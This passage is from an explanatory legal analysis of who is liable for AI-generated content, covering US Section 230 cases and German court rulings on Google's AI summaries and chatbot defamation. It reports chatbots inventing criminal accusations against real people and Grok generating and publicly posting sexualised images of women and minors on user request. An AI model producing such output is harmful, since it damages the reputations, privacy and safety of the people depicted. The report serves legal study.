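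Eugene Volokh objected in a 2023 paper, *Large Libel Models?*, that immunity for a model's libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". Kenneth Zeran could have sued the hoaxer, at least in principle, but a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses may have no human author to sue. The objection is partly about fairness, but it also fits the wording of the statute, which protects a service from liability for information that comes from "another" provider and so implies that there is one.

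Reason magazine raises the possibility that the chatbot might be the other provider, but the definition covers a "person or entity", and a program is presumably neither. Law professor Jess Miers told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions, which would make developers responsible for their chatbots' output.

Developers hire people to write sample answers and refine the model's style. Henderson and colleagues think this makes the company look more like an author than it would if it relied on ratings from ordinary users. But users can manipulate a model that learns only from them, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which soon produced large amounts of harmful speech. A company might therefore strengthen its legal position by using a less safe training method. Henderson and colleagues oppose blanket immunity, partly because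 the law can encourage worse design choices, and they also oppose broad liability.

They also note that a website may run a model that another company built. The host would then probably have Section 230 protection, because the output came from another provider, but the model's creator might not. This would matter to a trade directory that adds another company's chatbot to its pages. It doesn't help Google with its AI summaries, since Google built the model behind them.

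### The arguments for protection

Miers used to hold the opposite view. Her Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) made a full argument for protection, starting from the premise that generative AI is not exceptional technology. A language model works from text that other people wrote, as does the software that makes Google's snippets, which courts protect. She argued that if selecting, shortening and arranging third-party material doesn't make a company a content provider, using a more elaborate algorithm shouldn't either.

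She found support for this in *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), a decision by a federal trial court in New Jersey. Dennis Obado had complained about search results and suggested searches that paired his name with words such as "criminal". The court protected the search engines, reasoning that suggested terms show only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with those words. This seems to be the closest an American court has come to ruling on autocomplete. The court accepted the defence that Germany's highest civil court had rejected a year earlier.

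Miers argued that ChatGPT is a neutral tool, like the empty comments box on Roommates.com. In her view, OpenAI only offers a tool that responds to what people type; it doesn't ask for unlawful requests, and it builds safeguards to refuse them. She thought that companies without protection might abandon those safeguards, and that small developers couldn't afford the lawsuits. She also feared that claimants would coax a model into libeling them and then sue, using ChatGPT as a "personal perpetual litigation machine". Another Techdirt article, *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, called her argument convincing. It opposed a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have excluded generative AI from Section 230.

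The argument from training text is too broad, because human writers also learn to write from other people's sentences, and nobody thinks that makes a newspaper article third-party content. The argument is especially weak for invented facts, because there may be no earlier statement that the libel came from. *Obado* doesn't solve this problem, because the court there relied on the fact that other people had made the connection.

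When a commenter on the Techdirt essay asked what would happen if a model reached a conclusion that wasn't already on the internet, Miers replied that the training-text argument "isn't the strongest". She thought the strongest argument was that the user who types the query creates the content, but she wasn't sure what would follow once a system acted without any human prompt.

The user's role matters in some cases. If an angry customer tells a chatbot to write a review calling Tarnbrook's owner a convicted fraudster, the customer has supplied the accusation, and the chatbot acts much like a word processor, though it also writes the prose. But if a customer asks "Is Tarnbrook Roofing reliable?" and the chatbot replies that the owner is a convicted fraudster, the accusation did not come from the customer. The neutral tool argument also fails here, because the customer had a lawful purpose and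 still received a libel.

By January 2026, Miers, who had been one of the main academic defenders of broad protection, had largely changed her mind. She told Reason that developers are "at least partial 'creators'" of their models' output and that Section 230 therefore doesn't cover them. She still finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

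### *Bouck v. Meta*

The first detailed test involved advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, the plaintiffs lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which criminals talk up a cheap stock and sell their own shares to the people they have persuaded. According to extracts from the judgment quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), Facebook and Instagram advertisements led the plaintiffs to WhatsApp groups, where scammers pressed them to buy shares in a Chinese company, China Liberal Education Holdings. The shares became nearly worthless. One advertisement appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist, promoting free training in stock trading, with claims of "95% accuracy" and daily returns of 30 to 40%.

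The plaintiffs said that Meta had helped make these advertisements through three tools. Flexible Format chooses an advertisement's images, layout and placement. Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's pictures, text and other components into new combinations for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to alter images and write new versions of the text. They alleged that the scammers had used the tools to run at least 86 variations of the Subramanian advertisements.

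Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had provided everything fraudulent. On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The plaintiffs had alleged that Meta took part by "literally generating, using artificial intelligence, the images and text in the advertisements". Seeborg wrote that this, if true, would be enough to make Meta a provider of the information along with the scammers. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, quotes the distinction he relied on, that a service may "structure the information provided by users" but not "create the information itself".

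Seeborg cited an experiment in which a Reuters reporter requested an advertisement from Advantage+ Creative asking people whether they were interested in "making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced several that repeated the phrase, but it also added new lines, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such things without inspiration from the scammers, but said "that language is still the creation of Meta".

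Although the reporter supplied the promise of 10% a week, which was arguably the central part of the fraud, the tool added the false claim of a "proven system". It therefore seems to have made a material contribution even on a strict view. The reasoning applies more strongly to a chatbot that libels someone in answer to an innocent question, because that user didn't even suggest the libel.

A companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, shows how much depended on who wrote the text. Investment advisers and other financial professionals sued over similar advertisements that had used their likenesses, but they complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, not that its software had written them. Seeborg ruled on the same day that Section 230 barred the claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave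 to Amend*, 2026). He found that the tools for spreading the advertisements were neutral and that the scammers alone had chosen to include false endorsements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that *Bouck* can therefore be read to mean that new output loses protection while verbatim copies of a user's or a website's words keep it. On that reading, Tarnbrook could sue over the merged summary and the invented prison term but not over the quotation. The paraphrase would also be at risk of losing protection, because its wording is new even though its accusation isn't.

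Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who wrote about the decision for the firm Katten, make the best case for Meta. They argue that a generative tool depends on what the user types and works the same way whether or not the user is honest, so the logic that protects an amplification algorithm should protect it too. Their description of how the tool operates is accurate, but they don't address the difference Seeborg found decisive, which is that a generated advertisement may depart from what the advertiser wrote, while amplification leaves the advertiser's words unchanged.

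They also think he went further than he needed to. He could have found that Meta might have contributed materially to the scammers' advertisements, as Judge P. Casey Pitts of the same district did in *Forrest v. Meta* in 2024. By treating the text as Meta's own creation, he made it easier to argue that Meta is directly liable. Someone who helps another person break the law is usually liable only if they knew what that person was doing, but a company can be liable under federal law for its own false advertising even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

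Seeborg still had to consider whether Meta knew about the fraud, because one claim was for aiding and abetting it. He thought a jury could infer that Meta did know, because its review system had checked advertisements that were "facially ridiculous". Meta answered that the system was largely automated and could miss things. Seeborg called this answer confounding, since Meta had chosen to use software. Goldman criticises him for dealing so briefly with the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. Tushnet objects on her blog that the ruling penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none, and so creates the kind of incentive Section 230 was meant to remove.

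The ruling decided less than it appears to. On a motion to dismiss, the judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so Seeborg did not find that Meta's tool had written any of the text in the advertisements the plaintiffs saw. Evidence might have shown that the scammers wrote all of it and used the tool only to change the background. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, and Baran and colleagues note that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it.

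No evidence on these points will emerge in *Bouck* unless the case is revived, because Seeborg dismissed it on June 11, 2026, under a 1998 statute that blocks many state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying securities. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that the false statements were partly Meta's own, but that argument made theirs a securities case. Another judge followed his ruling on July 17 in two similar lawsuits against Meta. Eric Goldman's blog describes this as a familiar pattern in the Ninth Circuit, in which the argument that defeats Section 230 ruins the rest of the claim.

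A libel claimant doesn't face this problem. Proof that a company's own model wrote the accusation would help show that the company published it, and no securities statute would block the claim. The claimant would still have to prove fault. *Forrest*, an Australian mining magnate's suit over fake advertisements for cryptocurrency, has moved into discovery, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. The case may provide the evidence about how Meta's tools work that *Bouck* did not.

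### The lawsuits over Grok's images

The next ruling may concern images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. For a time, users of the social network X could tag Grok under someone's photograph and tell it to undress the person, and Grok would post the result publicly. Plaintiffs' lawyers say that it produced hundreds of thousands of explicit images of women and minors before xAI restricted the feature on January 8, 2026. Plaintiffs filed a proposed class action on January 23, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

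The argument from user prompts fits these suits much better than it fits a suit over a false answer about a roofer. The user chose the victim, supplied or pointed to the photograph, and asked for what made the image unlawful. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports that xAI denies responsibility in three pending cases, saying that users, not xAI, generated the depictions.

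The plaintiffs can answer that the photograph was harmless until Grok changed it, and that Grok alone supplied the body in the new picture. Under Seeborg's reasoning, a user's request doesn't make the result the user's creation. Grok also posted many of the images itself, so xAI did more than give users a tool. And a neutral tool must not encourage unlawful use. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two states, which brought the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images in November 2026, blame a "spicy mode". If xAI designed that mode to produce sexual images, the mode would be difficult to compare with an empty comments box.

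No court appears to have ruled on Section 230 in any of these cases. Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, wrote in January that it was far from certain that the Grok controversy would settle whether a model is a creator or a host. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, raised the same issue in March, when three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in California. Since then the parties have spent much of their effort on where and when the cases should be heard.

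X's terms direct users to sue in northern Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI asked to move the class action there and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The plaintiffs disputed that they had agreed to those terms. One had opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused both requests in September. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that a New York judge declined in July to halt the transfer of a woman's separate suit to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene.

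The class action's location matters because California's federal courts apply the Ninth Circuit's material contribution test, while a Texas court would look to a different appeals court. Judge P. Casey Pitts, who kept the case, also refused to dismiss *Forrest*. He held that Meta's role in producing the advertisements raised a factual dispute, so he couldn't dismiss the case under Section 230 at the outset. If xAI raises a Section 230 defence before him, he could easily say the same about Grok.

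### Do AI companies still rely on Section 230?

Meta raised the Section 230 defence in *Bouck*, and xAI has said that users made the images, which a company would need to show to use that defence. Companies behind free-standing chatbots have mostly made other arguments. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's review of the cases up to April, found that many disputes over conversational AI do not depend on Section 230. OpenAI, for example, won a Georgia libel case on ordinary defamation principles.

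One likely reason is that the defence is weak for an answer nobody else wrote. Another may be that, as with autocomplete, it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the output is the company's own protected speech. Claimants also have reasons to avoid the issue. They often challenge the product's design, since courts have sometimes allowed such claims to proceed without discussing Section 230.

Judges have so far been more willing to doubt the defence than to make a final ruling against it. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges are increasingly reluctant to apply it at the motion to dismiss stage when plaintiffs allege that AI tools contributed to unlawful content, and cites *Forrest* and *Bouck* as examples. Both rulings came from trial judges in one district and concerned advertising tools.

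An appeals court may take a while to review a judge's refusal to dismiss a case under Section 230, because the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling against Meta generally makes companies wait for a final judgment before appealing. If a judge instead dismisses the whole case under Section 230, the plaintiff can appeal at once. Within the Ninth Circuit, the quickest route to an appellate ruling on generated text is therefore an appeal by a plaintiff whose case against an AI company was dismissed.

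## How have German courts applied the search precedents to AI summaries?

German courts have ruled directly on AI summaries, whereas American courts have tested Section 230 on generated text mainly in cases about advertisements. The German courts had two Federal Court of Justice judgments to start from. In 2013 that court held that autocomplete suggestions were Google's own content, but that Google had to act only after a complaint. In 2018 it held that a search company must remove a link only after notice of an obvious violation. Regional courts in Munich and Berlin ruled on Google's AI summaries within four days of each other in 2026 and described the product in nearly opposite terms.

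### The summary about Verlagshaus24

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house, which has a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam) to the shop's name. On 20 January 2026, a search for the name with that word produced an AI summary. In PPC Land's translation, the summary began with "Yes" and included the claim that the shop was "known for dubious business practices". It then described how the supposed scam worked, through subscription traps and frequent name changes, and ended with advice for readers. A similar summary on 26 January added the claim that the shop sent bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never taken place.

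None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other firms that the summaries named. LG München I, the regional court that heard the case, found that the story about telephone calls evidently came from a law firm's article warning about a different business. Both summaries cited that article first, although it does not mention the publisher. Google's model had made the Tarnbrook mistake of attributing one company's misconduct to another.

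On 2 February the publisher's lawyers demanded in a letter and an email that Google stop showing the text. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, so the lawyers resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February a search still returned much the same claims. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the summary had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

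The publisher and its subsidiary applied for an interim injunction. This procedure is fast because applicants only have to make their case credible, often with sworn statements, so the findings of fact are provisional. On 28 May the court granted most of what they wanted. Its order bars Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary in the way they appeared in the two summaries. If Google disobeys, it risks the fines described earlier or up to six months' detention for its managers. The judges refused to limit the order to Germany. They awarded no compensation, because the publisher had not asked for any.

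### Whose statement was it?

German courts can order an infringer to stop whether or not it was at fault, but they expect much less of an indirect infringer. Google said it was at most an indirect infringer because its search engine automatically displayed information from other people's websites. In that case, it would have had to act only on an obvious violation. Google argued that the complaint had not revealed one, since it had no way of knowing whether the publisher was connected with the other firms.

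The judges held that Google was a direct infringer. They first noted that a results page shows links and extracts, whereas this summary answered the question with a "yes" and presented its findings in its own words, under headings that none of the linked pages used. They attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The judges gave most weight to the false connection between the companies. Because no linked page contained that claim, it could only be Google's own. This argument covers only hallucinations, whereas the argument from wording applies to any summary the model writes, including an accurate one.

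The judges also relied on the wider argument. Google had found online complaints from customers about unjustified payment reminders, paid subscriptions that never arrived and poor service, so some of the accusations did have a source. The court held that Google had adopted these complaints as its own by using them to write new statements that did not appear in that form in the reviews. Because the accusations damaged the publisher's reputation, Google had to show that they were true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough.

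Tarnbrook Roofing would be in a considerably stronger position under the Munich reasoning than under American law. If an AI summary paraphrased the forum member's false post about the company's owner, a United States court might still treat the accusation as third-party content. Under the Munich reasoning, Google would have made the accusation itself and would have to prove it true.

Google's right to free expression did not help it much either. The court classified the remark about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable, but this opinion rested on a false connection with other companies. The judges added that a machine-written opinion does not express anyone's convictions, and that offering AI search is mainly a business activity. An American court might be more receptive to the argument that a search company exercises editorial judgment.

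The publisher lost for two reasons. It had not disproved the statement that it worked with a debt collection agency, and the judges did not think this statement damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The other accusation, that the publisher sold subscriptions dishonestly, appeared in neither summary. Readers might have inferred it, but a court could not forbid Google to publish text that allowed that inference.

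### The search and autocomplete precedents

In 2018 the Federal Court was lenient about links because a search company usually can't ask a page's author about a complaint, and because the internet would be hard to use without search engines. Neither reason persuaded the Munich judges in the case of an AI summary. Google can compare the summary with its sources without contacting anyone. This is a realistic demand, since Xu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with an automated checker. But the comparison only reveals where a summary departs from its sources, so a faithful summary of the forum member's lie about Tarnbrook's owner would pass.

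The judges also said that AI summaries may be convenient, but the internet works without them because links already make the mass of online information usable. Google claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the court found that it had offered nothing to support this. Vetrugno argues that the search engine's privilege ends because summaries are not indispensable. This may give indispensability too much weight, since autocomplete is not indispensable either, and the Federal Court still let Google wait for a complaint before checking its suggestions.

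The 2013 judgment was therefore harder to distinguish. The Munich judges reasoned that an AI summary goes clearly beyond a suggestion because the system weighs the results, evaluates their contents and formulates an answer instead of a question. This explains why a summary can do more damage, but not why Google should be better able to foresee that damage. In 2013 the court had focused on foresight, asking what precautions Google could reasonably have taken.

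Only the judgment on links had limited Google's duty to obvious violations, but the Munich judges wrote as though the autocomplete judgment had done the same. Their approach is therefore closer to the autocomplete rule than they made it appear.

The ruling may be even closer to the search precedents, because the court left open whether Google has to do anything before somebody complains. In paragraph 45 of the judgment, the court says that one might consider starting the duty to check only when someone points out a possible violation. It didn't need to decide this, because the publisher had complained by email and through the form, and Google still had not compared the summary with its sources. But the court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

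The judgment therefore supports two different rules. The label "direct infringer" points towards publisher liability from the moment the summary appears. Paragraph 45 points towards notice-based liability, though stricter than the rule for links, because Google would have to investigate any specific complaint. The difference matters far more to a business that wants compensation for customers it lost before it discovered the summary than to one that only wants the text removed, which can easily send a warning. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to verify after notice may turn out to be more important than whose statement it was.

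The judges also worried about leaving people without protection. The publisher could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about it. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for an invented accusation that takes some investigation to disprove. Eugene Volokh had made a similar objection to immunity for language models in the United States. The judges' argument is a good reason to abandon the obviousness requirement, but a weaker reason to make Google liable before anyone complains, because a victim who can demand a proper investigation has a remedy, at least for the future.

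Google could not rely on the European safe harbour for hosts because the court found that it had done more than store other people's material. The safe harbour would not have ruled out an injunction anyway, since the Digital Services Act allows national courts to order even a protected host to end a violation. The defence would therefore have helped Google more against a claim for compensation.

### What users know, and what Google can promise

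At the hearing, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI-generated text blindly and can check it against the links. The judges accepted that this might be true but still held Google responsible, because readers' ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it.

The judges borrowed a rule from German press law about people who read only a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes complete sense by itself, the publisher is liable for what it says, even if the article inside corrects it. The AI summary also made complete sense by itself, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. The typical reader they assumed resembles the one the Federal Court assumed in its autocomplete judgment.

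Google also argued that the case was over because its machine learning had replaced the text. German courts normally presume a risk of repetition until the infringer signs an undertaking to pay a penalty for any further violation. Google had not signed one, and by its own account it could not rule out that the system would produce the same claims again. Such an undertaking would be harder for Google to keep than for a newspaper, which controls what it prints, because Google's system writes a new text for every search and would have to avoid certain claims however a user phrases the question.

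### The perfume case in Berlin

The Berlin claimant belonged to a perfume and cosmetics group that sells its brands through selected retailers. It objected to how Google's AI answered questions about "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins), cheap perfumes that imitate the smell of famous ones. The case covered both AI Overviews and AI Mode, a part of Google Search where users can ask the model questions and follow up on its answers. When a user asked for scent twins of a particular perfume, both functions listed companies that sold them and linked to their websites. For some searches, advertisements for imitations appeared directly above the AI Overview.

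The claimant argued that Google was using its trademarks to promote the imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application on 1 June. Under European trademark law, a company uses a mark only if it controls the use and makes the mark part of its own commercial communication. The judges relied on *Google France*, where the Court of Justice had held that when an advertiser chooses a brand name as a keyword, the advertiser uses the mark and Google does not. They also considered a 2022 judgment about Louboutin, in which the same court held that an online marketplace may be using a mark if shoppers could believe that the marketplace itself is selling the goods. The Berlin judges thought nobody would suppose that Google sells the perfumes in its search results.

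A claim under unfair competition law failed because Google and a perfume company are not competitors. Google earned nothing from the links in the AI text, and any help it gave the imitators was a side effect.

These grounds would have been enough, but the court also considered whether the answers were Google's own content. It held that Google neither presented them as its own nor adopted them. An ordinary attentive user, in the court's view, recognises that Google has merely created a "new search result format" that summarises other people's pages. Users would understand this even without an express reference to the source, because they don't expect Google to produce its own content. The court also found that Google had no decisive influence over the answers' content, which depended on what third parties had published.

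### Do the two rulings conflict?

The trade press soon presented the two rulings as conflicting. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* concluded that the question of liability was still wide open. Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings conflict. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls them "not necessarily contradictory" because the Berlin texts mostly kept to the content of the ordinary search results, while the Munich summary went beyond it. Grünecker thinks the two courts hold markedly different views of what a search engine does.

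The outcomes are compatible, because Google can be responsible for a false statement about a publisher without using anyone's trademark. The perfume company did not need to show that the lists were false, and it expressly told the court that it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice. The Berlin judges therefore did not address the question that takes up most of the Munich judgment.

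The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Both asked whether users would think that Google had adopted the text as its own. The Munich court thought the typical user reads a complete answer and has no reason to look further, while the Berlin court thought the user understands that the answer is a summary of other people's pages. They also disagreed about control, because the Munich judges stressed Google's algorithms and the Berlin judges the published pages, although retrieval-augmented generation uses both.

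The Berlin description of a summary as dependent on what third parties published doesn't fit a hallucination, because no third party published the claim. A court that preferred this description would still have trouble clearing Google in the Verlagshaus24 case. The choice between the Berlin and Munich views matters more when a summary accurately repeats a false claim from a web page. If Google's AI repeats the forum member's accusation against Tarnbrook's owner, the accusation is Google's own on the Munich view. On the Berlin view, it remains the forum member's, and Google would probably have to act only after being notified of an obvious violation.

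Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that search engines have long ranked and arranged information automatically, and that doing so in ordinary prose should not by itself make the operator responsible for the content. It also cites an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which does not treat providers as the authors of everything their models write. The code is weak support for this view because it was designed to address transparency and risk management, not to decide who is responsible for a libel.

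A more serious objection is that companies facing liability for every generated sentence will suppress lawful text. That fear shaped both *Zeran* and the German judgment on links, but it is a weaker objection for summaries. If Google deletes a doubtful sentence from a summary, readers can still open the pages in the results, whereas dropping a link makes somebody else's page much harder to find.

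### The professor in Aachen

A third regional court has since sided with the Munich court, in a case about AI Mode. The applicant was a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that a colleague alerted the doctor on 28 August 2026 to the answer that appeared in searches for his name with "Freistellung" (release from duties). According to the answer, he had been released from his duties, had a criminal conviction and had fought several cases in the labour courts. All of this concerned another former professor. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* reports that the criminal case was for sexual coercion.

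The doctor complained to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. His lawyer sent a formal warning on 15 September, which also achieved nothing. On 24 September the Aachen Regional Court prohibited three versions of the text without hearing Google first. It followed the Munich court in holding that the AI makes new statements by combining information from different sources, and that Google can check them. It added that if Google had asked its own AI about the doctor's objections, it would have discovered that the statements were false.

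Comparing a model's answer with its sources, as the Munich judges proposed, is a sounder way to investigate a complaint than challenging the model. A model that has confused two professors may correct the error when challenged, but it may also change a correct answer when the complaint is wrong.

The Aachen order also provides less support for a new rule than its reasoning suggests. Google had refused to act on two specific complaints, and the Federal Court's examples of an obvious violation include clearly confusing one person with another. The doctor might well have won under the 2018 rule for links, particularly as the judges already knew that the prosecution had concerned somebody else.

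### Other claims and the way to a higher court

Vetrugno sees the German rulings converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what its AI writes. His examples include a Hamburg decision of 23 September 2025, which applied personality rights to something a chatbot had made up. Pfitzer also compares the Aachen order to a ruling about Grok on the social network X. The rulings do show this pattern, but Vetrugno's list leaves out the Berlin judgment, and in some of the cases he includes, the outcome did not depend on whose statement the text was.

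In a Frankfurt case, plastic surgeons relied on competition law to challenge a Google AI summary about penis enlargement. Heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court was prepared to regard AI errors as a possible obstruction of other businesses under antitrust law. Such a claim depends on Google's market power and on the visitors a website loses when people read the summary instead, so a company with a smaller share of the search market might not face one. The surgeons lost on 10 September 2025 because the summary, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. The court's remarks about liability therefore didn't affect the result.

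Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal the Munich ruling, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled by early December. German law allows no further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in interim injunction proceedings, which include the Munich, Berlin and Aachen cases. For a final answer on Verlagshaus24, the parties would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit and take it through the lower courts again.

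Another case may reach the Federal Court sooner. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm based a company's responsibility for AI output on unfair competition law and gave permission to appeal. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court to revisit the question in that case. But the court could decide it without ruling on whether an AI summary is the operator's own statement under the law of personality rights, the point on which the Munich and Berlin courts disagree.

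## What have courts decided when a chatbot made false claims about someone?

German courts have mostly considered whose statement an AI summary is. In American defamation suits, the companies have focused more on disputing other elements of the claim, such as whether a reader would have believed the text and whether anyone at the company was at fault. By October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for libel in a chatbot's output, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The most important ruling since then only allowed a case to continue.

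### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl was writing about a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. He asked ChatGPT several times to summarise the complaint, and eventually it summarised a case that did not exist, in which a man called Alan Gottlieb accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, by Walters's lawyers, gives the name of the invented case as *Gottlieb v. Walters*.

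Riehl was unlikely to be deceived. He sat on the foundation's board and was an old friend of Walters. He had seen ChatGPT make things up before, had read several warnings that it might be wrong, and was using a version whose training data ended before the real lawsuit began. He knew within ninety minutes that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when there is no factual dispute for a jury to decide. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

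One ground was that the text did not state a fact. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters had argued the opposite, because OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool and people expect facts from research tools. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* gives OpenAI's position that its output is "probabilistic" and so can never really be a factual assertion. That argument is weak because readers can't see how a program chose its words, and "he embezzled the money" means the same thing however it was produced. Cason relied on a narrower point. In the extracts quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, she asked what a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would have understood. She concluded that somebody with his experience, who had seen the warnings, would not have taken the accusation as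 fact without checking it. She added that because Riehl did not believe the accusation, it conveyed no defamatory meaning.

Cason also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's place would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. She rejected his argument that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would hallucinate. A publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake", she wrote, since then no amount of care could protect a company from liability. She classed Walters as a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not answer this evidence.

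Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not recover punitive damages because he had not asked for a retraction. Because the accusation touched on a matter of public concern, he could recover presumed damages, which require no proof of harm, only by showing actual malice. Goldman writes in his post that the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance.

Suppose ChatGPT had instead told Tarnbrook Roofing's customers that its owner was a convicted fraudster, and some of them had believed it and hired another firm. Cason's reasoning on factual meaning would probably not apply, because it depended on a reader who knew too much to be fooled. Her reasoning on damages would not apply either, since Tarnbrook could point to lost contracts. Tarnbrook is not a public figure, so it could recover those losses without proving actual malice. But her finding on negligence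 could still defeat the claim. Tarnbrook would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and it would find little guidance in *Walters*, where nobody offered evidence of that.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta after its chatbot falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025 without a ruling. In October he sued Google in Delaware.

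His complaint begins with Bard, Google's chatbot in 2023. He says Bard had linked him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution. He complained on X in December 2023, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month. Google's legal department received further complaints from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025.

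The lawsuit concerns 22 later statements, from 14 August to 17 October 2025. (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as about Bard, but the earlier Bard statements are only background.) According to Starbuck, Google's AI products said that he had raped a minor, been convicted of assault and shot a man in the leg, and they cited sources that don't exist. Google doesn't contend that any of these claims about him are true.

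In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July. She applied Delaware's rule that a complaint survives if success is possible, a lower bar than the federal courts set. She did not have to decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed, for this motion only, that it can.

Google's main argument was that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. He had mentioned his children, his colleagues and two strangers who asked him about things they had learned from Google's AI. He also relied on the AI's answer that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe this one answer from a system he otherwise accused of constant fabrication. Adams thought it possible that the system kept track of its users and had counted correctly, which was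 enough at the motion to dismiss stage. But the system could also have invented such an exact figure, and Starbuck will need Google's records to support it.

Google also argued that Starbuck had "elicited" at least some of the statements himself. This argument has a sound basis for any statement that only Starbuck saw, because defamation requires publication to someone else. Mind Matters (2025), though, treats it as an attempt to escape responsibility for what chatbots tell people.

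*Walters* did not help Google at this stage. Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, and Adams had no such evidence. Delaware law also does not require that a recipient believed the statement, only that a recipient would understand it as defamatory. Starbuck also had a stronger position on damages than Walters did. Google said that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of harm, but Adams found that emotional distress would meet that requirement, and Starbuck had described his fear that somebody would attack his family.

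Because the parties agreed for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, he also had to allege actual malice. Adams accepted two main bases for that allegation: Starbuck's complaints to Google and Gemini's output about how Google had designed it. There appears to have been no appeal as of early December 2026.

### A chatbot's account of its own design

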